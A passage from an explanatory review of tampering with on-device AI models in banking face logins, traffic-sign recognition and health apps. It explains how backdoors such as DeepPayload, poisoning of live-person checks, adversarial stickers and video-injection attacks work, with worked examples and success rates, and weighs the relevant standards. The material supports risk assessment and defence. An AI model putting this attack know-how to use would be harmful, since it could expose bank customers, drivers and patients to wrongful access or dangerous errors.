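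Ren and colleagues had more success by making apps run their own models on inputs that the researchers supplied. This worked on 1,250 (83%) of the 1,511 popular apps they tested that used models on the phone, and on 88% of the 821 that stored models in custom formats. A custom format evidently does little to prevent someone from using a model without permission. It may be a greater obstacle to altering one, because adding a backdoor usually requires understanding the model file, whereas Ren and colleagues could rely on each app's own code to run the model. This may be why DeepPayload failed on 18 apps.

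Surveys of adversarial inputs measure how many intact models can be fooled. A check on the model file doesn't prevent these attacks, because the file is unchanged. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) covers 245 models from 62,583 apps. Existing attack methods worked directly on only 6.5% of the models, and the paper's improvements raised this to 47.4%.

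Huang and colleagues point out that being able to read a model isn't enough to attack a user. In the inventory, it's best to record separately whether outsiders can read the model and whether the app would detect a replacement.

### Models built into Apple's systems

There is less evidence about iPhones. The largest recent study, by Agyemang and colleagues, covers models Apple supplies with its operating systems, so it can't show how well banking or health apps protect their own models.

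Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from six system images and two devices, covering iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV. Many of the files are copies of the same model for different products. The researchers could read the weights in at least 368 of the 1,137 files without decrypting anything.

The model in the 16-byte experiment helps choose suggestions by deciding whether to group events or show the most recent one. Seven of its eight test answers flipped, and the eighth became a tie. In a second model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, changing 64 bytes reversed every answer tested.

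On an ordinary iPhone, an attacker with the highest level of access to the running system could read these models, but would also need to control the start-up process to rewrite them. Restarting the researchers' virtual phone restored the original answers.

The researchers also called the altered models directly and didn't observe any of Apple's own features acting on the wrong answers, so the experiments don't demonstrate a practical attack on iPhone users.

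Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports unrelated to these experiments. One described a crash when a program loads a particular hand-gesture model. The other two described internal build codes and an internal storage address that Apple had left in model files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It said the crash affects only the program that loads the model and "does not cross a security boundary", and the researchers agreed.

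They chose not to tell Apple that they had found no check on weights when the system loads a model, because exploiting this requires deep control of the device. They also didn't report that Apple's text-message filters had labelled eight or nine out of ten invented phishing messages as "transactional", which they considered a question of accuracy. Apple's reply therefore doesn't show whether it has accepted or dismissed the risk of altered weights.

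### Has an altered model harmed anyone?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a user being harmed because someone altered the model in a released app. The evidence that such attacks are possible comes from researchers' demonstrations on apps and devices they controlled. Some demonstrations leave the model unchanged. For example, Guyomard and colleagues, who work for the security company Skyld AI, fooled SafetyCore on a Pixel 6 with altered pictures.

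Two public collections are useful for checking whether this has changed. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and its case studies include researchers' exercises as well as real attacks. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, including harm from ordinary mistakes and misuse. Before counting an entry in either collection as a real attack with an altered model, a reviewer should confirm that someone changed the model without authority, that the model was in a product people were using, and that somebody acted on its answer.

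The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 affected a product in public use, but it took place on a server and involved a general chatbot rather than a financial, medical or educational app. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, reports that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, didn't directly affect the financial industry. That doesn't establish whether anyone altered the models hosted there.

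The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that attacks are rare, because they are easy to overlook. A backdoored model answers correctly most of the time, and a patient who receives a wrong result would probably assume the app had made an ordinary mistake. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the model file from that patient's phone and an approved copy to compare it with. The patient may have deleted the app by then, and the developer may not have kept an approved copy.

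There are also good reasons to think such attacks really are uncommon. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a rebuilt banking app can use ordinary malicious code to steal the password, which is simpler than altering a model and waiting for a trigger. Altering the model makes more sense when the attacker wants to control its answer, such as whether a face matches. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often these attacks happen, so a reviewer has to set priorities by how exposed each model is and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

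## Face authentication: possible harm and required tests

A single error by a face login can let a stranger into someone's bank account, so a reviewer should examine its model early. Many phones have a built-in face login that apps can use. Some apps include their own instead, which Li and colleagues attribute to a wish for flexibility and compatibility. The developers of these apps then have to protect the face model themselves.

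### How a face login decides

A typical face login works in five steps:

1. The camera captures a picture or a short video.
2. A live-person check judges whether the camera sees a real person or a fake, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask.
3. The face model turns the picture into an embedding.
4. The app compares this embedding with the one it stored when the owner registered.
5. The app accepts the person if the similarity between the two is above a fixed threshold.

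Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, describe the comparison in terms of cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. Multiplying each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adding the results gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the faces are more alike by the model's measure.

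Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the app has stored (2, 1, 2) for the owner and the threshold is 0.7. All the embeddings below have a magnitude of 3.

- The owner takes a new picture, which gives (2, 2, 1). Then a · b = 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, and the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. The app accepts her.
- A stranger's picture gives (−1, 2, 2). Then a · b = 2×(−1) + 1×2 + 2×2 = 4, and the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. The app rejects him.

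Raising the threshold makes it harder for strangers to get in, but at 0.95 this app would reject the owner too. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons with strangers, for every demographic group. They also recommend that the system fail to match fewer than 5% of genuine users. The false match rate doesn't account for backdoors or, as NIST warns, for people who actively impersonate the owner.

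### How a trigger can admit anyone

Suppose an attacker calculates the embedding (2, 2, 1) from a photograph of the owner and makes it the fixed output of a DeepPayload backdoor.

When the stranger now holds up the trigger, the original model still calculates (−1, 2, 2), but the selector replaces it:

y = 1 × (2, 2, 1) + 0 × (−1, 2, 2) = (2, 2, 1)

The stranger's similarity score is 0.89, the same as the owner's. Anyone else with the trigger would get the same score, because the score no longer depends on the face. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, since it would shut out the owner as well. The live-person check may not help either, because the stranger is a live person standing in front of the camera.

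Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple face authentication app. When a person held up a hand-written sign, the app identified them as the person the researchers had chosen. The published evidence is two screenshots, with no success rate for the login as a whole.

Their separate test of the trigger detector, which found the hand-written "T" in pictures of faces in 21 of 29 cases (72.4%), gives some idea of how reliable the attack might be. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Attempts by one person in the same light aren't independent, but the attacker can move the sign or step closer. NIST permits five consecutive failures before the system must impose a delay, or ten if it has an adequate live-person check, so a limit on attempts would do little to stop this attack.

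### Who could lose in three arrangements

The harm depends on where the system makes its decision and what happens next.

| Arrangement | What the attacker must alter | Who could lose from wrongful access | Who could be unable to log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone decides and unlocks something stored on it | The victim's phone | The phone's owner | The phone's owner |
| The phone decides and tells the bank's server "accepted" | The attacker's own phone | A customer whose photograph the attacker has, or the bank | A customer whose own phone has an altered model |
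| The server receives the picture and decides | The server's model | Customers whose embeddings the attacker has planted, or the bank | Every customer |

In the first arrangement, the attacker has to get the altered model onto the victim's phone and later hold that phone up to their own face. A distant criminal would find both steps difficult, but a partner or colleague might manage them. NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's device because attacks on a central system could affect many more people.

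A server that acts on an "accepted" message without verifying it is the most exposed, because the attacker needs only their own phone. They may not even have to alter the model, since someone who controls the app can change the code that reads the model's output or try to send a false "accepted" message. Protecting the model file therefore wouldn't fix this design.

A better design requires proof that the message came from the owner's phone. NIST allows face recognition only with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a secret key. A successful face check unlocks the key, and the phone uses it to sign the server's request. An altered model on the attacker's phone can't unlock a key that exists only on the owner's phone. The weak point may then be the registration of new phones, so a reviewer should ask whether a face check alone is enough to register one.

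When a supplier says that the server makes the decision, it helps to ask which of the five steps run there. If the phone calculates the embedding and the server only compares it, an altered phone can send the owner's embedding. NIST also lets the live-person check run on the user's device. An attacker could disable that check on their own phone and hold up a photograph of the victim. The face model on the server, even if intact, would then correctly recognise the victim.

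If the server performs every step of face authentication, each trigger of a DeepPayload backdoor in its model would normally open only one person's account, because the backdoor returns one fixed embedding. An altered live-person check on the server could weaken the protection of every account. Whether the customer or the bank ultimately bears the loss depends on banking rules.

An attacker can also make a model reject the right people. If the altered model gives (−1, 2, 2) for the owner, her similarity falls to 0.44 and she can't log in. She may well assume this is an ordinary failure. Chen and colleagues surveyed 80 volunteers. Of the 73 who had used face recognition, 59 (81%) said a system had failed to recognise them at least once, and 35 (48%) said one had mistaken them for somebody else. These figures count people who remember any such error, so they don't give the error rate per login.

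Being locked out is usually just a nuisance if there is another way to log in, and NIST requires services to offer one that doesn't use biometrics. But a criminal who has already stolen the owner's password might lock her out deliberately so that she stops using face login. The consequences are worse for someone who is trying to open an account or claim a benefit and has no other login yet. A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which covers identity checks for these applicants, requires an easily found way to complain about failures and delays, and recommends offering help from trained staff when an automated comparison fails.

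### Poisoning the live-person check

An attacker could also target the model that decides whether a real person is present. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make such a model accept one particular fake while still rejecting others.

Researchers chose a picture of a face displayed on a screen. They used a neural network to hide features of that picture in genuine photographs of other people, making only tiny changes around the eyes and mouth. They then replaced some of the live faces in the training data with these altered photographs, still labelled as live. A model trained on this data could learn to associate the hidden features with a live person, and so accept the picture on the screen as live.

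The researchers used two public collections of face videos: SiW, with 4,778 videos of 165 people, and OULU-NPU, with 4,950 videos of 55 people. They attacked two detection methods, STDN and PatchNet. These are the main results for their own poisoning method:

| Detection method and data | Share of data replaced | How often the chosen fake passed | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
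| STDN, SiW | 50% | 100% | 12.68% and 19.06% |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 100% | 2.56% and 1.98% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 43.33% | 8.37% and 8.00% |

The average error combines the rate at which the model accepts fakes with the rate at which it rejects live people. In the STDN test, this error rose by half according to figures from Iwamatsu and colleagues, although they describe it as almost unchanged. A developer who knew the expected error rate would probably notice the increase. The PatchNet results are more worrying because the error fell slightly, so ordinary tests would not reveal a problem.

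The attack requires a great deal of access to the training data. The researchers replaced only live faces, so the percentages presumably refer to the live part of the data, and an attacker would have to control at least half of it. The experiments also used existing recordings, so they don't show that the chosen fake would pass if someone held it up to a new camera. Even if it passed, the face in the picture would have to match the victim's account.

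Chen and colleagues object more generally to research on poisoned face models. They consider these attacks far from feasible because outsiders rarely have access to the training data. This objection is strong when the attacker is a lone criminal trying to poison a bank's face login. It is weaker when the attacker works for a company that supplies training data or finished models, such as the vendor of the apparent live-person check that Sun and colleagues found in 81 apps.

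Chen and colleagues propose an attack they consider more practical. An insider registers their face while wearing a specially designed patch, and other people can then pass as the insider by wearing the same patch. The researchers tested this on six face recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, and the success rate reached 100% in some settings. The attack plants a misleading embedding among the stored faces but leaves the model and its training data unchanged, so checking the model file would not detect it. The main risk is to shared systems, such as the entrance to a university or office, because a bank customer who registered this way would mostly expose their own account.

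### Fraud that leaves the model intact

Altering a face model is difficult, but criminals can instead give an intact one false pictures. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's picture with another before the model processes it. For example, they might send a deepfake of the victim's face through a virtual webcam, a program that supplies video in place of a real camera. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards body CEN, gives this example and lists agencies in France, Germany and Spain that have identified such attacks as feasible.

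There is also evidence that criminals use false video. NIST reports that many emerging attacks on remote identity checks combine injection with AI-generated pictures or video. Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive injection attack detection certification* mentions scams in Germany, Spain and Asia.

It is much harder to say how often these frauds succeed. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* (2026) cites a forecast of more than four billion injection attacks by 2028. The forecast comes from a market report that Biometric Update helped to produce, and it covers attacks rather than victims. The forecast is reasonable evidence that the industry expects a large problem, but weak evidence of the size of the losses.

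Some effective attacks are even simpler. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), Cao, Zhu and colleagues used a computer to find colours of light that fooled the live-person check, then lit printed portraits in those colours with an ordinary smart bulb. The portraits passed that check more than 96% of the time, and 88% got through the whole process, which also included a picture-quality check and the face comparison.

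Cao and colleagues also surveyed people working in the industry, who considered cheap, visible attacks a greater threat than sophisticated, invisible ones. Respondents said such attacks had already threatened commercial products. These are only professionals' opinions, but they fit the other evidence.

The evidence on altered face models comes from laboratory demonstrations, so deceptive pictures and video are the more urgent concern for most face logins, although nobody has reliably measured how common either attack is. A developer who lets the phone report "accepted" still needs to deal with altered apps, because an attacker would have good reason to try one.

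### What the tests and standards cover

Suppliers often cite a standard or a certificate to support their claims about face logins. Most of these documents concern deceptive inputs, and a supplier can meet them without showing that anyone would notice if the model had been replaced.

**ISO/IEC 30107-3** (*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3*, 2023) explains how to test a system's resistance to fakes presented to the camera or another sensor, and how to report the results. It excludes attacks that take place elsewhere and the security of the system as a whole, so it covers neither injected video nor replacement of the model. Part 4, which adapts the tests to mobile devices, has the same limit and doesn't apply to devices that rely solely on remote recognition.

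**CEN/TS 18099** deals with injected pictures and video. An earlier part of the ISO standard identifies nine places where someone could attack a biometric system, and CEN/TS 18099 covers only the one where an attacker replaces the picture before the system extracts facial features. Replacing the model and evaluating cryptographic protections are outside its scope. A supplier preparing for these tests may still gain some protection against altered apps, for example by blocking programs that intercept the app's functions, but a certificate isn't evidence that the supplier has tested this protection against a replaced model.

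CEN approved the specification provisionally, for an initial three years. An international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, was a working draft in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, runs **FIDO biometric certification**. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), independent laboratories test how accurately a system matches faces and how well it detects fakes. They don't test whether someone could replace the model.

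FIDO Alliance's (2024) certification policy requires a company that significantly updates certified face verification software to submit an analysis of the change. FIDO then decides whether the product needs another evaluation. Certificates for remote face verification expire after three years. These rules apply to changes that the company knows about and reports, so they don't protect against an attacker who secretly changes the model.

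A certificate applies to a particular version of a product. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* list, for instance, includes version 9.0.3 of iProov's Dynamic Liveness, with a certificate that expires in January 2028. A reviewer should check that the app uses the certified version, although a matching version number doesn't prove that the file is unaltered. The reviewer should also check which policy the certificate names, because FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* now lists a separate policy for face verification.

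iProov's listed false acceptance rate of 0.021%, or about one in 4,800, isn't directly comparable with NIST's limit of one in 10,000. FIDO counts complete login transactions, which can include several attempts, whereas NIST counts individual comparisons, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that iProov misses the limit.

**NIST SP 800-63-4**, the current edition of the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, goes further than the other three. For remote identity checks, it requires technical measures to establish that the images come from a real camera, such as detecting virtual cameras and jailbroken or rooted phones. It also requires independent laboratories or researchers to test the face recognition and attack detection periodically. For logins, it recommends that the service assess the integrity of the camera and the device, for example through attestation.

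These measures could expose some altered apps or phones. But the biometric rules don't specifically require a service to confirm that the face model in use is the one the laboratory tested. NIST uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it only recommends the integrity assessment for logins and device attestation during identity checks.

In a public comment on the draft guidelines, *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) argued that existing tests with fakes don't find the vulnerabilities of the best current systems, and that evaluators should actively search for weaknesses. The final guidelines refer to security evaluation methods of this kind. However, they also weaken the testing requirement by changing "shall" to "should" in the provision that services test resistance to fakes in the specified way.

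An active search could still miss a backdoor planted before certification, because evaluators don't know which trigger to show the camera, and finding an unknown trigger requires specialised methods. If someone replaces the model after certification, the laboratory's results no longer apply to the software the customer is using. A supplier who relies on any of these certificates should therefore be able to explain how the service checks that a customer's phone is running the tested version.

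## Traffic-sign recognition: possible harm and vehicle rules

The harm from a misread traffic sign depends largely on what the system does with the reading. Usually the system passes it to a driver, who can also see the road, whereas a face login acts on its model's output immediately.

### How a wrong reading could cause harm

Some drivers mount a phone on the windscreen and run an app that detects traffic signs. When the model recognises a stop sign or a speed limit, the app reminds the driver to stop or slow down. If the model misses the sign, the driver gets no reminder, but the car does nothing by itself. A collision follows only if the driver also misses the sign and someone is in the way. A collision is most likely when the driver has come to rely on the app.

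Li and colleagues used their DeepPayload backdoor to make a real driving assistance app misread a stop sign. When the sign carried a trigger sticker, the altered app reported "no stopping". The published evidence is two screenshots, which show that the misreading is possible but not how often it would happen as a car approaches. The attack failed on several other driving assistance apps in their sample.

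A "no stopping" sign normally forbids drivers from stopping at the roadside. A driver who saw that message at a junction might be confused, but probably wouldn't take it as permission to drive across. The greater danger is that the driver gets no reminder to stop.

Many cars recognize traffic signs and show them on the dashboard. A wrong speed limit can mislead a driver for longer than a missed stop sign, because the limit applies until the next sign. The error may also matter most where people are most vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, point out that 25 mph signs in the United States are usually in residential or school districts. A driver who relies on the display and misses the new sign might keep going at the old speed.

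If the system also controls the car's speed, a wrong reading can cause harm before the driver has checked it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway. The car could brake suddenly, and the car behind could hit it. A driver who can override the system still has to notice the mistake and react within seconds.

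Map data could contradict a false sign, so it matters whether a car uses anything besides its camera. Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition for 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US. For 12 of the 13, the websites and manuals mentioned only the camera. This is weak evidence that the cars don't use maps, because a manual doesn't have to describe how the software works.

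### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on sign recognition work against cars that people can buy, and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. All the attacks were adversarial inputs. The researchers put printed stickers on signs to stop the cars from detecting the signs, and did not change the cars' models.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. They tried three attack methods on each pairing. Because they couldn't inspect the cars' own models, they designed each sticker using a publicly available model, then made a second version using a different one. This gave 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each.

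The attack worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average reported in the original papers was 51.6% against models that the attacks weren't designed on.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The low average understates the risk for that car's owner, because two of the six stickers hid a stop sign every time.

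The two percentages also measure different things, which probably explains part of the gap. Earlier papers mostly counted the camera frames in which a model failed, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it, which is closer to what matters on the road.

For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They started roughly 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes about 22 seconds to cover at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The tested cars therefore had far more time to recognise each sign than they would have in traffic, so the results may overstate how hard it is to hide a sign.

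The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars tested still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about 3 seconds.

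Memory of this kind affects the two main types of attack in opposite ways. Suppose the system has n opportunities to detect a sign as the car approaches, and the attack fools the model with probability p each time. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work at every opportunity, because a single correct detection puts the sign in memory:

P(sign hidden) = pⁿ

To create a false sign, it only has to work once:

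P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.9 and n = 10, the chance of hiding a sign is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. The chance of creating a false one is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is almost exactly 100%. The difference is also large for weaker attacks and shorter approaches:

| Chance of fooling the model each time (p) | Opportunities (n) | Chance of hiding a sign | Chance of creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 81% | 99% |
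| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 99.999% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that a car at normal speed has at least two to five opportunities to recognise a sign. Ten would be realistic for a long approach, or for a system that needs only a fraction of a second each time.

The formulas assume that the opportunities are independent, but the same sticker in the same light tends to give the same result from one moment to the next. If every opportunity gave the same result, an attack with p = 0.9 would have a 90% chance of success in both cases, however many opportunities there were. The true chance of hiding a sign with ten opportunities is therefore probably between 34.9% and 90%.

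The value of p also changes with distance, and the researchers' version of the formulas allows for this. An attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half has an average success rate of 50%, but against a car with memory it never hides a sign and always creates a false one. When the researchers applied their formula to hiding attacks on research models that the attacks weren't designed on, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

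But memory may not explain the results on the cars themselves. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". The other attacks may have failed because the cars' models were too different from the public models used to design the stickers.

### False signs on commercial cars

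A later experiment, published by Ma and colleagues in November 2025, supports the prediction that false signs are easier. They used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising to a person but that a model recognises as a traffic sign. They drove two commercial cars, whose models were also intact, past these posters ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

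Memory alone can't account for the difference between 6.67% and 97%, because the two studies used different attacks, cars and signs. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between a hiding attack and a false-sign attack from the same earlier paper. They calculated that, with memory, the hiding attack would succeed 12.4% of the time and the false-sign attack 64.2% of the time against research models other than those used to design the attacks.

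A researcher in the back seat watched the displays and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared, so the 97% figure also doesn't mean that the cars braked. Ma and colleagues demonstrated unnecessary stops only in a simulation, where the vehicle stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs.

The posters were also somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the pictures for real signs, but fewer than half (41%) thought they were likely to appear in daily life. A passer-by might well notice such a poster without realising how it could affect a car.

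### What carries over to an altered model

Neither study measured how an altered model would behave in a car. But the same reasoning applies to a backdoor if ordinary code outside the model keeps the signs in memory.

A backdoor meant to hide a sign would have to respond to its trigger at every opportunity. With ten independent opportunities, DeepPayload's best trigger (89.3% recall) would hide a sign 32% of the time, and the handwritten "T" (58.1%) only 0.4% of the time. A backdoor that created a false sign would need to respond only once, so even the "T" would succeed in more than 99.9% of approaches. These figures are rough because volunteers took the photographs separately, not from a moving car.

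The altered phone app instead replaced one sign with another. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, but they explain that its success would depend on how the system handles conflicting readings. If the system keeps its first reading, the trigger has to work from far away, when the sticker looks smallest. If a later speed limit replaces an earlier one, the trigger has to work just before the car passes the sign. With a stop sign, the display might alternate between the right sign and the wrong one. A supplier should be able to say which of these its system does.

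Memory could also help expose a backdoor. At DeepPayload's false-alarm rate of roughly 1.7%, a car that checked one picture a second would have a false alarm about once a minute. If the attacker's chosen answer was a traffic sign, the car would keep showing the driver signs that weren't there. To avoid this, an attacker would need a detector with far fewer false alarms.

Memory does not help if someone alters a model to ignore every stop sign, because p is then 1 and the sign stays hidden however many opportunities there are. Routine tests should catch such a crude change, though. An attacker who can rewrite the car's software may also be able to disable the memory.

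### UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity

In many countries, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity conditions for this approval. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The United States isn't part of this approval system, so a car sold there doesn't need to meet the regulation.

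The manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect it against them and test the protection before approval. It must then monitor vehicles on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated as high.

The regulation doesn't mention machine-learning models or training data. But a model file is part of the vehicle's software and data, which the manufacturer must protect from manipulation. The manufacturer also has to consider several threats that could lead to a compromised model:

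- Someone changes the software before an update, and the normal update process then delivers it.
- Someone obtains the cryptographic keys that the software provider uses for updates.
- A supplier provides hardware or software that someone has designed to enable an attack.

The last of these is broad enough to include a model with a backdoor. But the listed countermeasure is only to follow cybersecurity best practices, so a manufacturer could probably gain approval without testing any model for hidden behaviour. A reviewer should ask whether the manufacturer's risk assessment lists the sign-recognition model and its training data.

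The rules offer less against adversarial signs. UNECE lists manipulating sensor information as a threat, with the example of a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor. The countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but someone who puts up a poster beside the road needs no access to the car. For falsified driving data, the regulation suggests comparing information from different sources. This would be more useful against adversarial signs, since a map might show that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is implausible.

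### UN rules on software updates

Manufacturers can change a sign-recognition model after approval by sending an update. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires them to record what each update is for, which functions it may affect and whether it affects any approved system. They must also confirm that they will carry out the update securely and that it has passed its tests. In its summary of the technical requirements for the vehicle, the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) says the manufacturer must protect the delivery of updates and ensure that they are authentic and complete.

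These are useful protections against someone replacing a model during an update. They wouldn't stop a backdoor that entered through the training data, because the update containing it would be genuine.

The regulation also provides for software identification numbers that inspectors can read from the vehicle, and the manufacturer must protect these numbers from unauthorised changes. If the vehicle doesn't store them, the manufacturer must declare the software versions and make them readable through a standard interface. Inspectors can therefore see which version the vehicle reports, but a matching number doesn't prove that the model is unaltered. The car or the inspector would still have to check the model file itself.

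The rules on identification may soon become more detailed. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 proposal to amend 13 UN regulations, including those on driver assistance and automated lane keeping, by adding provisions on software identification and software updates. Manufacturers would have to tell testing organisations which hardware and software influence a system's performance. That might well include a sign-recognition model, but the summary of the proposal doesn't mention models.

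### AI safety and speed assistance

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals directly with AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in an AI component. Manufacturers have no legal duty to follow the specification.

The specification's guidance on training data and testing could make a model's history easier to trace. But it mainly addresses unintended failure, and a safety case built on it might barely cover deliberate tampering. ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely to that standard. A supplier who offers ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence of model integrity should therefore also show how its cybersecurity work covers the model.

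Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have needed a speed-assistance system that alerts drivers through the accelerator pedal or other feedback when they exceed the speed limit. The system can get the limit from road signs, maps or signals from road infrastructure. Drivers must be able to exceed the limit it suggests and to switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

These rules set performance targets to keep errors low in real driving. They don't require the manufacturer to show that the sign-recognition model is free of backdoors, and a backdoored model could meet the targets if its trigger didn't appear on the test route. Drivers can override the system, which reduces the harm when it reads a speed limit as too low. This helps less when it reads the limit as too high, because the driver gets no warning.

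### Whether a driver's phone app is covered

None of these vehicle rules covers an app on a phone in a windscreen mount. The two UN regulations apply to the approval of vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 to systems installed in production vehicles, and the EU speed-assistance rules to equipment that new cars must have. The app may give the same advice as a built-in system, but its developer doesn't need vehicle approval. General product rules may still apply.

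The rules are different if the app runs on the car's own computer. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to secure any dedicated environment in which a vehicle stores and runs third-party software. They must also consider attacks through connected devices, which would include a phone plugged into a USB port. These provisions protect the vehicle from the app, but they don't require anyone to check that the app reads signs correctly. A car could safely isolate the app, and the app's compromised model could still give the driver a wrong speed limit.

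The developer of a sign-reading app therefore can't use the car's approval as evidence about the app's model. A reviewer needs separate evidence that the app checks its model file and that someone has tested the model on signs with stickers or other unexpected marks, although such a test would probably miss a backdoor.

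## Health apps: possible harm and medical-device rules

A wrong answer from a health app may go unnoticed until a clinician examines the patient. Most people can't check a mole app's answer, for example, by looking at the mole. Some wrong answers also make patients less likely to be examined.

### How a wrong answer could harm a patient

The apps Li and colleagues altered in their DeepPayload survey included ones that detect skin cancer, screen for diabetic eye disease and confirm that a patient has taken medication. Language models that give health advice can cause similar harm and can also give a wrong dose.

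| App | Wrong answer | Possible harm | Where a clinician might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion check | "Benign" for a melanoma | The cancer spreads before treatment starts | At a later visit, if the patient makes one |
| Skin-lesion check | "Suspicious" for a harmless mole | Worry, an unnecessary appointment, perhaps a biopsy | At the appointment, or when a laboratory examines the biopsy |
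| Diabetic eye screening | "No disease" for a damaged eye | The patient loses sight that treatment could have saved | At the next screening, which may be a year away |
| Diabetic eye screening | "Disease" for a healthy eye | An unnecessary referral | At the eye specialist's examination |
| Medicine confirmation | "Taken" for a missed dose | The illness gets worse, and the doctor may raise the dose | By counting pills, testing blood or watching the video |
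| Medicine confirmation | "Not taken" for a dose the patient took | The patient takes a second dose | Probably not before the second dose |
| Language model | Too high a maximum dose | Poisoning | When a pharmacist checks a prescription, but probably not for medicine sold without one |
| Language model | Advice against a vaccine | A preventable illness | When a doctor reviews the patient's vaccinations |

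False reassurance is usually harder to catch than a false alarm, because it keeps the patient away from anyone who could correct it, whereas a false alarm usually sends them to such a person. This also applies when a nurse runs the eye-screening app in a clinic. If a specialist looks only at the positive results, nobody will see the cases the app missed, so it's worth asking the clinic whether anyone also checks a sample of the negative results.

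Confirming that a patient has taken a medicine differs from the other uses because the patient may be the attacker. If a clinical trial pays participants for each confirmed dose, a participant has a reason to alter the model on their own phone. If they did, the trial would record doses that nobody took, and the researchers might underestimate both the drug's benefits and its side effects.

### How overall accuracy can hide missed cancers

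Suppose 10,000 people use a mole app and 100 of them have melanoma. The app detects 90 of the 100 melanomas and correctly reassures 90% of the other 9,900 people. Then someone alters the model so that it detects only 80 melanomas.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected | 90 | 80 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 20 |
| People without melanoma whom the app reassures | 8,910 | 8,910 |
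| Correct answers overall | 9,000 (90.0%) | 8,990 (89.9%) |
| "Benign" answers that are wrong | 1 in 892 | 1 in 447 |

The app now misses twice as many cancers, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, because melanoma affects only 1% of users:

change in accuracy = share of users with melanoma × change in detection rate = 0.01 × 10 points = 0.1 points

A developer would be unlikely to notice this, because even in a check of 10,000 answers, an unaltered app's measured accuracy typically varies by about 0.3 points by chance.

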